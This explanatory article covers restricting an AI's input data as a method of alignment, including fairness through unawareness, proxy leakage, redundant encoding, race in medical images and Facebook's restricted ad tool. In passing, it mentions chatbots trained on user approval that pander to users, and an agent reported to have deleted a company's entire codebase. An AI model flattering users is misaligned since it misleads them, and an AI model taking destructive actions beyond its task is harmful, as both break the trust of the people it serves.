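# Restricting what data an AI may use as a method of value alignment

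## What does it mean to align an AI by restricting its data?

One way to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system act in line with human values is to limit the information it gets. A bank can leave sex out of the data that its credit model uses. A company building a chatbot can remove instructions for growing dangerous pathogens from the text the chatbot learns from. A person can give an AI assistant access to their calendar but not their email. These are input restrictions, which are rules about what data a system may learn from, receive or fetch, rather than about its goals or outputs. They are simple to state, but it is harder to tell whether they work, because the withheld information can often be inferred from the remaining data.

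### Where input restrictions fit in value alignment

Value alignment is the work of getting an AI system's goals, values and behavior to match what people intend. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities that more than 100 participants discussed in Singapore in May 2026, defines it similarly. But scientists do not yet understand what coherent goals or values today's leading systems have, if any, so in practice most of the research aims at "ensuring that AI behaves as intended." *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines misalignment as a propensity to act against human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. These groups can disagree about what data an AI should use. If a lender would earn more by including applicants' sex in its model, a rule against doing so expresses the values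 of legislators and applicants, and the lender only tolerates it.

Most alignment work tries to change what a system does with its information rather than restrict that information. Some of this work concerns the objective, the quantity a system is trained to maximize. Objectives are easy to get wrong. For example, developers who reward a chatbot for answers that users approve of can end up with one that panders to each user's opinions. Other work trains systems on feedback, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people rate a model's answers and the ratings serve as the reward. Developers also test and filter a system's outputs, and make sure people can approve or stop its actions.

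An input restriction limits the data a model can use without changing its objective. This appeals to the bank because it can delete a column instead of defining fair treatment of women for every possible application. Outsiders can also check the deletion, and the Alan Turing Institute's *Attribute Removal (Fairness Through Unawareness)*, a short guide for practitioners, lists an audit trail for regulators among the method's uses. But because the objective is unchanged, a model whose only objective is to predict default will still use any available data that helps it do so, including proxies for sex if sex predicts default.

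### Three places to withhold data

Training is the earliest of them. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, begins with pretraining, in which it learns patterns and most of its basic knowledge from a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Post-training then refines its skills and behavior with further examples and feedback. Pretraining data filtering means removing chosen material before pretraining begins. O'Brien and colleagues did this in 2025 with text about biological hazards, and *Singapore Consensus 2026* cites their experiment as evidence that a filtered model resists later attempts to teach it the missing subject. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a filter that removes most discussion of AI, as part of a test of whether the text a model reads about AI affects how the model behaves.

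The people who run a model can also withhold data from it when it makes a decision. A credit or hiring model works from a fixed list of facts about each person, and its operators can remove items from the list. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US federal regulator, requires creditors to ensure fairness without collecting or using an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex.

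Barring a model from using a sensitive attribute is different from barring the lender from collecting it. A lender that collects the attribute but keeps it from the model can still check how the model treats each group, which it can't do directly if it may not collect the attribute. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) explores a middle option, in which cryptographic protocols let a lender train and test a model for fairness on encrypted attributes without applicants disclosing them.

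The last point at which data can be restricted is when the language model is running. The model then relies only on its training and its context, which is everything it reads when it produces an answer, including the user's question, the developer's instructions, attached documents and stored notes from earlier conversations. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. It calls tools, which are other programs such as a search engine, an email client or a code interpreter. Tools bring in new data, so an agent assembles much of its context as it works, and nobody can review that part in advance.

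The usual restriction on agents is least privilege, a rule from computer security that gives a program only the access its current task needs. An agent looking for a free hour next week can read the calendar, but it can't read the mailbox or delete anything. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) summarizes a companion report that puts least privilege first among ten principles for managing agents. The rule limits actions as well as data, which matters because agents can do damage. *Singapore Consensus 2026* reports that in July 2025 an agent deleted a software company's entire codebase.

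Restricting data in one of these places does not restrict it in the others. A model whose pretraining data excluded material on pathogens can still read about them through a search tool, and a job application can have the name removed before it is given to a model trained on the whole web.

### The vocabulary of a loan

Suppose a bank wants to predict which loan applicants will fail to repay. Its records of past loans include each borrower's income, existing debts, years in the current job and postal code. These are features, the inputs a model uses to make its prediction. The records also show whether each borrower defaulted. This is the label, the outcome the model learns to predict.

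A label may be a poor record of what it is meant to measure. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) describe a city that wants to predict crime and uses arrests as the label. Neighborhoods with more police have more arrests, even if their residents break the law no more often than anyone else. No restriction on the features can fix such a label. The label also differs from the decision. In lending, the label is whether a client defaults and the decision is whether the bank lends, and the bank learns the label only for people it lent to.

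The borrower's sex is a protected attribute, meaning that law or morality forbids or limits treating people differently because of it. A blind model does not receive this attribute as an input, while an aware model for the same task does. A proxy is a permitted piece of data, or a combination of several, that carries information about the withheld attribute. First names, for example, are an obvious proxy for sex. Proxy leakage occurs when the withheld information enters the bank's decisions through proxies.

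Suppose that the model gives 1,000 applicants a default risk of 10 percent, and that 100 of them default. The model is well calibrated at that score, which means that the predicted risk matches the rate at which the outcome occurs. But if 72 of the 600 men and 28 of the 400 women default, the actual rates are 12 percent for men and 7 percent for women. The score is then too low for men and too high for women, and a bank that sets interest rates by it charges women for more risk than they carry. Calibration within groups is the stricter property that each score matches the actual rate in every group.

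The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* sets out the philosopher Brian Hedden's argument that calibration within groups is the only statistical measure fairness requires, because without it the same score means different things for different people. Hu objects that a model can be calibrated for men and women but not for groups formed by dividing the same applicants in some other way. Only a perfectly accurate model would be calibrated for every possible grouping.

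Disparate treatment, a legal term, means deciding about people differently because of a protected attribute, as when the bank charges women a higher rate for being women. Disparate impact, also a legal term, is a difference between groups in the outcomes of a rule that does not mention the groups. If the bank lends to everyone with an income above a certain line, and 60 percent of male applicants but 42 percent of female applicants clear it, the rule has a disparate impact on women. Computer scientists use "disparate impact" loosely. Kilbertus finds them applying it to the ratio of the two approval rates (here 0.7), to the difference between them (18 percentage points), and to any gap that arises without active use of the attribute. Deleting sex from the inputs rules out explicit disparate treatment almost by construction, but it does not rule out disparate impact.

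### Fairness through unawareness

The best-known input restriction has a formal definition. Fairness through unawareness is the idea that a system is fair if protected attributes are not among its inputs. Write A for the protected attribute, X for the other features and Ŷ for the prediction. A predictor satisfies the condition if it has the form

Ŷ = f(X), where A is not in X.

A model of the form f(X) gives two applicants with identical features the same prediction, whatever their sex. An aware model has the form f(X, A), so its predictions for them can differ. Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017), in *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*, count any predictor as unaware unless it applies separate rules to separate groups. They class unawareness as parity of treatment rather than parity of impact.

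The definition constrains the form of f but not how X relates to A. If incomes differ between men and women, a model that uses income can satisfy the definition even when P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman) differs greatly from P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man). The term also covers only deliberate omission. Wang and colleagues distinguish it from cases where the attribute is missing for other reasons, such as applicants declining to give it.

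*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011; published 2012) is an early criticism of the idea in research on fair algorithms. Its appendix, "Catalog of Evils," includes discrimination by redundant encoding, in which a test that looks neutral stands in for a forbidden one. Dwork and colleagues describe this as a successful attack on "fairness through blindness," the practice of ignoring attributes such as sex or race. They wrote that deleting the Facebook fields for a user's sex and for interest in men or women almost surely does not hide homosexuality. They propose measuring how similar two people are for the task at hand, which is the "awareness" in the title. Two applicants' chances of a loan may then differ by no more than the distance between the applicants on that measure.

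*The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, 2016) defends restricting the features a model may use. It observes that people often have a moral sense of whether an input is fair to use, and that existing fairness measures were based on outcomes and left this out. It defines a model's process fairness as the share of people who consider every one of its features fair. If U is everyone and U_f is the set of people who accept feature f, the score is |⋂ U_f| / |U|, with the intersection taken over all the features in the model. The score can therefore be no higher than the share of people who accept the model's least accepted feature. Because people's judgments determine which features count as unfair, these can include many besides the attributes that the law protects.

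A year later, Kusner and colleagues supplied what is now a common, compact formal definition of unawareness, though they thought unawareness inadequate. They described it as a baseline that had recently become popular and cited Grgić-Hlača and colleagues for a more general form, but set it aside because a person's other attributes can contain information analogous to the protected attribute. They proposed counterfactual fairness instead, which requires a prediction to stay the same in a hypothetical world where the person had belonged to another group. Kilbertus reports that unawareness is generally considered inadequate, though some disagree for particular settings.

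### Two reasons to withhold data

People disagree about unawareness partly because they confuse two reasons for it. The procedural reason is that using the information is wrong in itself, and the instrumental reason is that leaving it out will produce better results. A bank may leave an applicant's sex out of its lending decisions because nobody should pay more for credit for being a woman, or because it expects women to get more loans that way. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues make much the same distinction. They connect fairness of process with deontological ethics, in which some acts are wrong whatever their consequences, and fairness of outcome with utilitarian ethics.

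Procedural reasons for restricting data can apply even when the data is accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of airport security, where every bag goes through the scanner even though some travelers pose more risk than others. Many people regard scanning everyone as the essence of fair treatment, and would be suspicious of a system that searched only higher-risk travelers.

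Evidence about outcomes can refute an instrumental reason for restricting data, but not a procedural one. Suppose a study finds that a bank's credit model that is blind to sex turns down more creditworthy women than a model that can use it. The study refutes the instrumental case for blindness, at least for that bank and those data. Someone who holds that sex has no place in a credit decision may decide that the principle does not justify this harm, but the study has not shown the principle to be false. People's actual opinions often mix the two kinds of reason. Some of the people whom Grgić-Hlača and colleagues surveyed rejected a feature but accepted it on the supposition that it made predictions more accurate, so their objection was presumably never purely procedural.

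Other restrictions are more clearly instrumental or procedural. Filtering pathogen protocols out of training text is purely instrumental. Training a model on virology papers wrongs nobody, so there would be little reason to keep the filter if it did not make the model safer. Consent-bounded use, which means using a person's data only for purposes that the person has agreed to, is mostly procedural. A hospital that feeds records into a model against its patients' wishes wrongs them even if the model turns out to be good.

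Even a procedural reason for restricting data depends on the restriction withholding something, and evidence can test whether it does. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, whose argument appears in the same encyclopedia entry, consider a model that predicts who will succeed as a programmer. Its data do not include sex, and it learns that a math degree is a good sign. Society steers men toward math and women away from it. They argue that if being likely to study math is part of being male in such a society, the model is still aware of sex. Weinberger disagrees, and holds that a causal account of discrimination still works if it focuses on the signals of sex and race. The dispute is partly about what sex and race are, which no experiment on a credit model will settle. But anyone who objects to the use of sex, and not just to a column labeled "sex", has to consider what the other columns reveal about sex.

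## How can a system use an attribute it was never given?

### One postcode

A bank can delete one column from its data and still have another that contains much of the same information. Suppose the bank's past applicants belong to two groups of equal size, A and B, and its loan officers approved 70 percent of the applicants in A and 40 percent of those in B. The town has two postcodes, and 80 percent of A but only 20 percent of B live in postcode 1. Within each group, the officers approved the same share of people in both postcodes, so the postcode itself did not affect their decisions. The bank now trains a model to predict those decisions, leaving out the group and using the postcode as the only feature.

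Because the groups are equal in size, 80 percent of the applicants in postcode 1 belong to A. The best score that the model can give them is the past approval rate there:

0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.64.

In postcode 2 the shares are the other way round:

0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.46.

Members of A therefore score 0.8 × 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.46 = 0.604 on average, and members of B score 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.46 = 0.496. The gap has shrunk from 30 points to 10.8, or 36 percent of its original size. That figure is the square of 0.6, the difference between the shares of A and B who live in postcode 1. The difference is squared because each postcode contains some of both groups, which brings the two postcodes' scores closer together, and each group has members in both postcodes, which brings the group averages closer too.

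But the bank has to approve or reject each applicant. If it approves everyone who scores above 0.5, it approves all of postcode 1 and nobody in postcode 2, which means 80 percent of A and 20 percent of B. The threshold has widened the gap to 60 points, twice the gap its officers produced. A model given the group would score every member of A at 0.70 and every member of B at 0.40, so the same threshold would approve all of A and none of B. Leaving out the group therefore reduced the gap from 100 points to 60.

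The two postcode scores follow a general rule. If f(x, A) and f(x, B) are the aware model's predictions for someone with features x, the best blind prediction is

f(x) = P(A | x) · f(x, A) + P(B | x) · f(x, B).

The blind model's prediction is an average of the aware model's predictions for the two groups, weighted by how probable each group is given the other features. If those features determine a person's group, one weight is 1 and the blind model predicts exactly what the aware model would.

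### Many weak proxies

Few features reveal as much about a person's group as a postcode in a segregated town, but weaker features can reveal more when combined. If each of several yes/no features is true of 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B, someone who guesses a person's group from one feature is right 60 percent of the time. With more features, the natural rule is to guess A if most of the answers are yes.

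If the features are independent within each group, the number of yes answers follows a binomial distribution. With 25 features, a member of A averages 15 yes answers, with a standard deviation of about 2.4, and has an 85 percent chance of a majority (at least 13). With 101 features, the average is 60.6, the standard deviation is 4.9, and the chance of a majority (at least 51) is 98 percent. The chance rises because the average's lead over an even split grows in proportion to the number of features, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number.

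The bank's model could use the result of this vote instead of the postcode. With 25 features, 48 percent of the original gap in scores would remain, and with 101 features, 92 percent would remain, even though no single column looks suspicious.

The number of columns in a dataset is a poor guide to how much it reveals about a withheld attribute, however, because real features overlap. A person's rent, commute and postcode all reveal roughly the same thing. If every pair of features has a correlation of r within each group, then n features are equivalent to only about n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones in the vote. With a correlation of just 0.1, the 101 features are equivalent to about 9, and the vote is right about 73 percent of the time instead of 98. Adding more features with the same correlation would never make them equivalent to more than 10.

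Features can also reveal more together than separately. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) gives the example of the language a person speaks at home, which indicates much more about whether they are an immigrant once the country is known. A model that combines features can use this kind of pattern, but a simple vote misses it because it counts each answer by itself.

### Omitted-variable bias

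In a linear model, algebra shows exactly where the influence of the missing attribute goes. Let y be the outcome, x a permitted feature and a the protected attribute, and ignore constants. The true relation is

y = bx + ga,

where b is the contribution of the feature itself and g is that of the attribute. The attribute is related to the feature by a = dx + e, where e is noise that is uncorrelated with x. Substituting this for a gives

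y = bx + g(dx + e) = (b + gd)x + ge.

A blind model is given only x. Since ge is uncorrelated with x, it acts as ordinary noise, and the model's coefficient on x is b + gd instead of b. The extra gd is the omitted-variable bias, which is zero only if the attribute does not help predict the outcome (g = 0) or is unrelated to the feature (d = 0).

The postcode example fits this formula. Let a be 1 for members of A and x be 1 for postcode 1. The address had no effect of its own, so b is 0. The attribute is worth 30 points, so g is 0.30. The share of A is 0.8 in one postcode and 0.2 in the other, so d is 0.6. The blind coefficient is 0.18, the difference between the scores of 0.64 and 0.46.

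The bias can also make the model give a feature too little weight. Suppose long service in a job makes people more likely to repay, but the group with the lower repayment rate tends to have longer service. Then gd is negative, and the blind model gives long service too little weight for people in both groups.

Tschantz traces the use of this idea in debates about proxies to a report by the US Federal Trade Commission. It suggests a test in which an auditor trains the model with and without the protected attribute and compares the weight on the suspected proxy. In the example, the weight falls from 0.18 to 0 once the group is included, so the postcode was only a proxy for the group. But the test can mislead when two features are equally informative. Ridge regression, a common method that discourages large coefficients, splits the weight evenly between them, so an auditor would find that each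 is a proxy for the other. Lasso regression, a related method, may drop either one.

### Redundant encoding

Computer scientists call it redundant encoding when the remaining data contain the withheld attribute in another form. Dwork and colleagues listed this weakness in their catalog. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, measured it in seven datasets that fairness researchers often use. They trained classifiers to predict the protected attribute from all the other data and scored them by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of a group above a random nonmember. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. How well the other data predicted the attribute varied widely between datasets. The AUC was 0.68 for race in a dataset on employment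 and 0.69 for race in Compas, a set of criminal records. It was 0.93 for sex in Adult, a dataset on income, and 0.998 for sex in a collection of chest x-rays.

If other inputs encode the attribute and the attribute predicts the label, any adjustment that picks up the encoding reduces the model's errors, so training keeps it. This can happen without anyone intending it and without any part of the model corresponding neatly to "sex" or "race."

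A more flexible model can recover an attribute from more kinds of encoding. Tschantz imagines an attribute that equals the product of two permitted features. A model that can only add features has trouble recovering the attribute, but one that can multiply them recovers it exactly. If the data also include a noisy copy of the product as a third feature, the simpler model will use that copy, while the more flexible model does not need it. A regulator who banned the third feature would therefore hamper only the simpler model.

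Redundant encoding also passes on errors in the labels. Ceccon and colleagues changed the labels of some members of the disadvantaged group from a good outcome, such as a high income, to a bad one. They then trained models on the altered data and tested them on unaltered data. In Adult, the models correctly recognized a larger share of high earners among men than among women. This gap grew from 8 percentage points to 21 when the researchers changed a fifth of the women's good labels, and to 55 when they changed all of them. In Compas, where the features reveal much less about race, even changing all of the disadvantaged group's good labels did not significantly change the gap.

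The likely reason is that a model must be able to identify women to apply the false labels only to them. Otherwise the errors spread across both groups. The datasets differ in other ways too, but when the researchers removed the strongest proxies one by one within a dataset, the false labels widened the gap less.

### When is a feature a proxy?

Tschantz sorts the several meanings people give to "proxy" by how the suspected proxy P, the protected attribute T and the model's prediction are related.

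On the loosest definition, P is a proxy for T if the two are correlated. This covers the postcode, but also almost everything else, since most facts about people correlate at least weakly with race. Whether P counts as a proxy also depends on which population is measured. Tschantz points out that a correlation could be absent worldwide, strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta. His best counterexample is a genetic test for the sickle cell variant. The result correlates with race, but if doctors use it to predict sickle cell anemia, it seems odd to call it a proxy for race.

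A stricter definition adds that P must have a causal influence on the prediction. One version requires that there be two values, p and p′, for which

m(x′, p) ≠ m(x′, p′),

where m is the model and x′ stands for the other features, held fixed. The postcode meets this condition, since changing it moves a person's score from 0.46 to 0.64. A correlated column that the model ignores does not. The sickle cell test still counts, though, because it both correlates with race and changes the prediction.

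To exclude the test, we have to ask why P is useful. The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz reserve the term "proxy discrimination" for cases where P is useful because of its link to T. One sign of this is that P stops predicting the outcome once T is known. The sickle cell test is not a proxy in this sense, because it still predicts anemia among people of the same race. The postcode is a proxy, because it does not predict the outcome within any group.

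Other writers ask whether somebody intentionally chose P in order to reach T. By that test, the bank in the example would not be discriminating by proxy, since its staff may never have noticed who lives where. Tschantz finds that intention is usually an aggravating factor rather than a requirement. He concludes that no single definition is correct, and that the term "proxy discrimination" fits better as more of these relations hold and as they get stronger. He thinks an outright ban on weak proxies would rule out almost all classification.

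### Hellman's hard proxy problem

Hellman (2025), a legal scholar at the University of Virginia, begins her draft *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* with the fact that the law often forbids the use of race or sex even when it would make predictions more accurate. In those cases, g in the algebra above is not zero, so a model trained for accuracy has something to recover from other data. If a bank bans zip codes, the model will rely on the next best substitute, and if the bank bans that, on the one after it. Hellman calls this the practical proxy problem. She argues that behind it is a harder, conceptual problem, which is to explain what makes a feature a proxy for a protected attribute at all. The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson named this the hard proxy problem.

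She tests the existing answers on a few cases. In one, the law bars a life insurer from using genetic information, but its model uses membership in a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Prince and Schwarcz's definition handles this case well, because membership predicts claims only through its link to the genes. It does worse with a lender whose model uses zip codes and rejects a disproportionate share of Black and Latino borrowers, because zip codes also reflect wealth and income and so predict repayment even among people of the same race.

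Johnson's own theory requires that past discrimination explain why the feature picks out the people it does. The zip codes meet this requirement, but the support group probably doesn't, since people with an illness would seek each other out even in a perfectly just society.

The US Supreme Court has used intent as the test. In 1979 it considered a Massachusetts law that favored veterans for state jobs when 97.7 percent of veterans were men. It held that the law was not sex discrimination unless the legislature had adopted it because of its effect on women. By that standard, neither the support group nor the zip codes are proxies, and machine learning would almost never involve proxies.

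For Hellman, the purpose of calling a feature a proxy is to claim that using it should face the same burden of justification as using the protected attribute itself. Whether that claim is right depends on why some attributes are protected and on what discrimination is, particularly whether it concerns a decision-maker's reasons or the causes of the decision. Both questions are contested, so the hard proxy problem is too.

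Her own view is that causes matter most, and that race and sex are protected because treating people differently on those grounds tends to demean them. A degree from Wellesley, a women's college, is therefore a proxy for sex, because rejecting its graduates expresses much the same thing as rejecting women. Being the first in one's family to attend college is not a proxy for race, even if a university favors such applicants in order to admit more Black and Latino students. Zip codes are a closer case, but the well-known history of excluding Black neighborhoods from lending makes them a plausible proxy for race.

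The postcode example supports her main claim. Even with all the numbers known, Prince and Schwarcz would call the postcode a proxy and the Supreme Court would not. More data about the town would not settle that disagreement.

Her starting point needs qualifying, because a model recovers whatever predicts the label, and the label may be wrong. In their experiments, Ceccon and colleagues falsified records in a way that made being a woman a stronger predictor of a low recorded income. Where real data contains similar errors, correcting the labels would remove part of the problem without requiring a theory of proxies.

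A regulator can also avoid the question by limiting the gap in outcomes directly, whatever features produce it. Disparate impact law does roughly this but is easier on the lender. Several legal scholars Tschantz surveys think a company can usually defend a model as a business necessity, because it predicts something the company cares about. So those who want to treat proxies as strictly as the attributes behind them still need to answer Hellman's question.

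Hellman's own answer works best for features that have a public meaning, as a women's college does. Its implications for a combination of 101 weak features are much less clear. The combination means nothing to anyone, yet a bank that used it would turn away almost the same people as a bank that used group membership itself. If a proxy has to express something demeaning, a crude substitute like the college counts, but the combination may not, even though it is a nearly perfect substitute. Hellman could reply that the combination takes on the meaning of the group once people know what it tracks. But then whether a model uses a proxy would depend on whether anyone has checked what the combination tracks.

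### Race in medical images

The best-known case of a proxy that experts could not see comes from radiology. Radiologists generally assumed that an x-ray does not reveal a patient's race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained standard image-recognition networks to predict patients' self-reported race from the images alone. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for x-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. The networks also did well on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data.

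The researchers then looked for the proxy. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, breast density with 0.54 and the patients' diagnoses with at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65, while the networks reached more than 0.95 from the images. The information was spread across the picture, since a ninth of an x-ray was usually almost as good as the whole. The team filtered some x-rays so heavily that its own radiologists could not tell that they were x-rays, and the networks still recognized race. The networks seem to have combined weak proxies, although the researchers could not say what these were.

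The study shows that images contain information about race, but not that diagnostic models use it. Gichoya and colleagues write that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different groups, but their experiments don't show this. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) came closer to testing it in *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the study. They trained a network to detect disease, froze it, and trained a new final layer to predict race from the features the network had already learned. The new layer predicted race with an AUC of 0.86. This shows that information about race was available inside the network, but not that the diagnoses depended on it.

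Later researchers got lower figures from the same kind of test. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) found an AUC of 0.64 for a disease model trained with several precautions, such as using only frontal x-rays and one image per patient. They also cite Glocker and colleagues, who found that disease models encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on ordinary photographs. If so, learning to diagnose disease adds little to the racial information any image network would pick up.

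Results differ for a newer kind of model that learns from x-rays paired with radiologists' reports. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested one such model on 480 x-rays. The model's features predicted which patients were Black with an AUC of 0.78, while three experienced radiologists who looked at the same images did only slightly better than chance. The model also missed disease more often in Black patients than in white patients, and this gap was wider than the radiologists'. The researchers suggest that the model's encoding of race may explain the gap, but they did not establish this.

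The type of scan affects how much demographic information an image contains and where in the image it is. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes networks that could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart but were much worse at predicting race, especially at other hospitals. They seemed to rely on known differences between the patient populations. Networks predicted race very accurately from MRI scans of the heart, and *An investigation into the causes of race bias* reports that they still did so after researchers had removed the heart from the images. Much of the information was in the fat under the skin and in flaws in the images. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* reports an AUC of 0.95 for mammograms, higher than Gichoya and colleagues had found.

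The largest recent comparison suggests that much of the harm arises at the threshold, as it did at the bank. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest x-ray models in each of two hospitals. None was significantly better at ranking sick patients above healthy ones in one racial group than in another. But with the same threshold for every patient, 107 models in one hospital gave significantly more false alarms in some racial groups than in others, with a median difference of 12 per 100 x-rays that did not show the condition. In the other hospital, 54 did, with a median difference of 6 per 100.

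The same pattern appeared when the researchers used features from a network with random weights, which had learned nothing from any image. So the difference does not depend on a network learning to recognize race. It could come from race, from how ill the patients were, or from how the hospital took the x-rays. A hospital can sometimes reduce such a difference without using race. Lotfinia and colleagues cite a study by Lotter, who narrowed a racial gap in missed diagnoses by setting separate thresholds for x-rays taken from different directions.

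## What happened when deployed systems were denied protected attributes?

### Two versions of one advertising tool

The x-ray experiments found information about race inside diagnostic models but could not establish that the diagnoses depended on it. A more direct test is to remove the protected attribute from the inputs of a system already in use and see what changes. Researchers can rarely do this, because companies seldom run versions of the same system with and without the attribute side by side. Facebook did so for almost three years because of a lawsuit.

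Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool let an advertiser upload a list of people, such as its customers, and found the users who most resembled them. In 2018 the civil rights organization National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook for letting landlords hide housing ads from protected groups. Facebook settled in March 2019 and agreed to build a restricted version of the tool for housing, job and credit ads. This version, Special Ad Audiences, ignored users' age, gender, relationship status, religious views, political views, school, interests and zip code. The original stayed available for other ads, so anyone with an advertising account could give both tools the same list.

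*Algorithms that “Don’t See Color”* (Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) compared the tools using public voter records from New York. The researchers made seven lists of 10,000 voters, ranging from all women to all men, and had each tool build an audience of about 2.3 million people from each list. They then bought Facebook ads promoting Google's search engine and recorded who saw them. The ads had to be neutral because Facebook automatically recognized housing, job and credit ads and would not have allowed the original tool to be used for them.

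With the all-female list, the ads' audience was 96.1 percent women using the original tool and 91.2 percent using the restricted one. With the all-male list, it was over 99 percent men using the original tool and over 95 percent using the restricted one. The ads reached more men in general, and a list that was half men produced an audience of about 70 percent men with the original tool. Compared with that audience, the all-female list raised the share of women by about 66 percentage points with the original tool and 61 with the restricted one. The restriction more than doubled the share of men reached from the all-female list, from 3.9 to 8.8 percent, but an employer using the restricted tool would still have reached about ten women for every man.

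Age followed the same pattern. The researchers made six lists that each covered one age bracket, and both tools found people of roughly the right age. The biggest difference was for voters over 65, where the restricted tool's audience was up to six years younger on average.

An all-female list is a hard test for a blind model because gender is one of the few things the voters on it share. A model that looks for similar people therefore gains a lot by inferring gender from other data. Most advertisers' lists are more mixed, so Sapiezynski and colleagues also tested a realistic one, acting as an employer who wants to hire people like its current staff. They generated every possible Facebook company email address with two to five letters before the @ sign, and Facebook matched about 11,000 of them to users. When they ran a generic job ad to the restricted audience built from this list, 88 percent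 of the people it reached were men, compared with 54 percent for an audience built from random Americans. Facebook reported that 63 percent of its employees were men, so the restricted tool may have exaggerated the imbalance. But the experiment covered only one employer, and the people with short addresses may not have been typical of its staff.

The percentages also depend on a second algorithm, which selects who in an audience sees an ad. The researchers sent three job ads to the same restricted audience of users similar to random Americans. Men made up 54 percent of the people reached by the generic ad, 66 percent for an ad for jobs in artificial intelligence, and 28 percent for an ad for supermarket jobs. This does not undermine the comparison between the two tools, since both used the same ad, but even a perfectly balanced audience would not have guaranteed balanced delivery.

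### Measuring race without data on race

Facebook did not ask users for their race or tell advertisers the race of the people who saw their ads. Sapiezynski and colleagues inferred the racial makeup of audiences from Facebook's estimates of how many people an ad could reach each day. They used voter records from North Carolina, which include race, to make reference lists of 900,000 Black voters and 900,000 white voters. Then they measured how much of each list an audience contained.

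In the paper's worked example, an ad aimed at the reference list of white voters could reach 81,000 people a day. An ad aimed at one of the audiences could reach 397,000, or 360,000 if the advertiser excluded everyone on that list. The difference of 37,000 is the number of people in both, so the audience contains about 46 percent of the reachable white voters. If it contains a much smaller share of the reachable Black voters, it is skewed toward white voters.

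From a list of 10,000 Black voters, the original tool built an audience that included 61 percent of the Black reference list and 16 percent of the white one. The restricted tool's audience included 62 and 12 percent. From a list of white voters, the original tool built an audience that included 42 percent of the white reference list and 17 percent of the Black one, while the restricted tool's audience included 36 and 10 percent. When the researchers repeated the test with other random lists, the restricted tool was as skewed as the original for white lists and slightly more skewed for Black ones.

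This method is seriously limited because advertisers could choose only the country in which the tool looked for people, so most of each audience was probably outside North Carolina, and nobody knows the race of those users. Sapiezynski and colleagues call the results suggestive rather than conclusive. The race test also differs from the gender test because Facebook had never asked for users' race, so the restriction could remove only proxies for it, such as zip code and interests. Many other proxies evidently remained.

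Zang, in *How Facebook's Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity*, used the same method in January 2020 and January 2021, with reference lists of a million Black and a million white voters. In both years the restricted audiences skewed toward the main race on the advertiser's list. The skew was larger when the listed voters had names or zip codes typical of their group, even though the tool was not supposed to use zip codes. But for lists of Asian voters, Zang found no significant skew in the restricted audiences in 2021.

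Facebook once sorted users into "ethnic affinity" groups based on what they liked and posted, and let advertisers target those groups. For *Algorithmic Bias and Historical Injustice*, Matthew, Miller and Tucker (2024) bought ads aimed at each group in August 2017, reaching more than 531,000 people. Each group's ads appeared more in places where the census counted more people of that group. The ads for the African American group also reached more people, relative to the local Black population, in states where slavery was legal in 1861. Matthew and colleagues attribute this to larger differences in those states between the cultural pages that Black users and other users engage with. An algorithm that infers race from behavior finds the people whose behavior is most distinctive, and they may not represent the whole group.

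### From hidden inputs to corrected outcomes

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, alleging that the restricted tool relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Meta settled and agreed to stop using the tool for housing ads. *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers* (Cormican, 2022), a notice to advertisers, announced that Meta would drop it for job and credit ads too. Meta stopped advertisers from creating new audiences with the tool that August and planned to pause the remaining ones in October.

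Its replacement, the Variance Reduction System, corrects outcomes instead of withholding data. For each housing ad, the system compares the demographic mix of the people who see it with the mix of those eligible to see it, weighting eligible users by how many ads they normally see. If women make up 50 percent of the weighted eligible audience but account for 60 percent of the ad's views, the "variance" is 10 percent. When the difference is too large, the system raises or lowers the bids it makes for the advertiser to show the ad to particular users. The component that adjusts the bids does not receive anyone's race or gender. But the system as a whole needs both to measure the difference, so Meta takes gender from users' profiles and estimates their race.

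The Justice Department announced targets for the end of 2023. The variance had to be 10 percent or less for sex in 91.7 percent of housing ads, and for estimated race in 81 percent. A court was to oversee Meta's compliance until June 2026.

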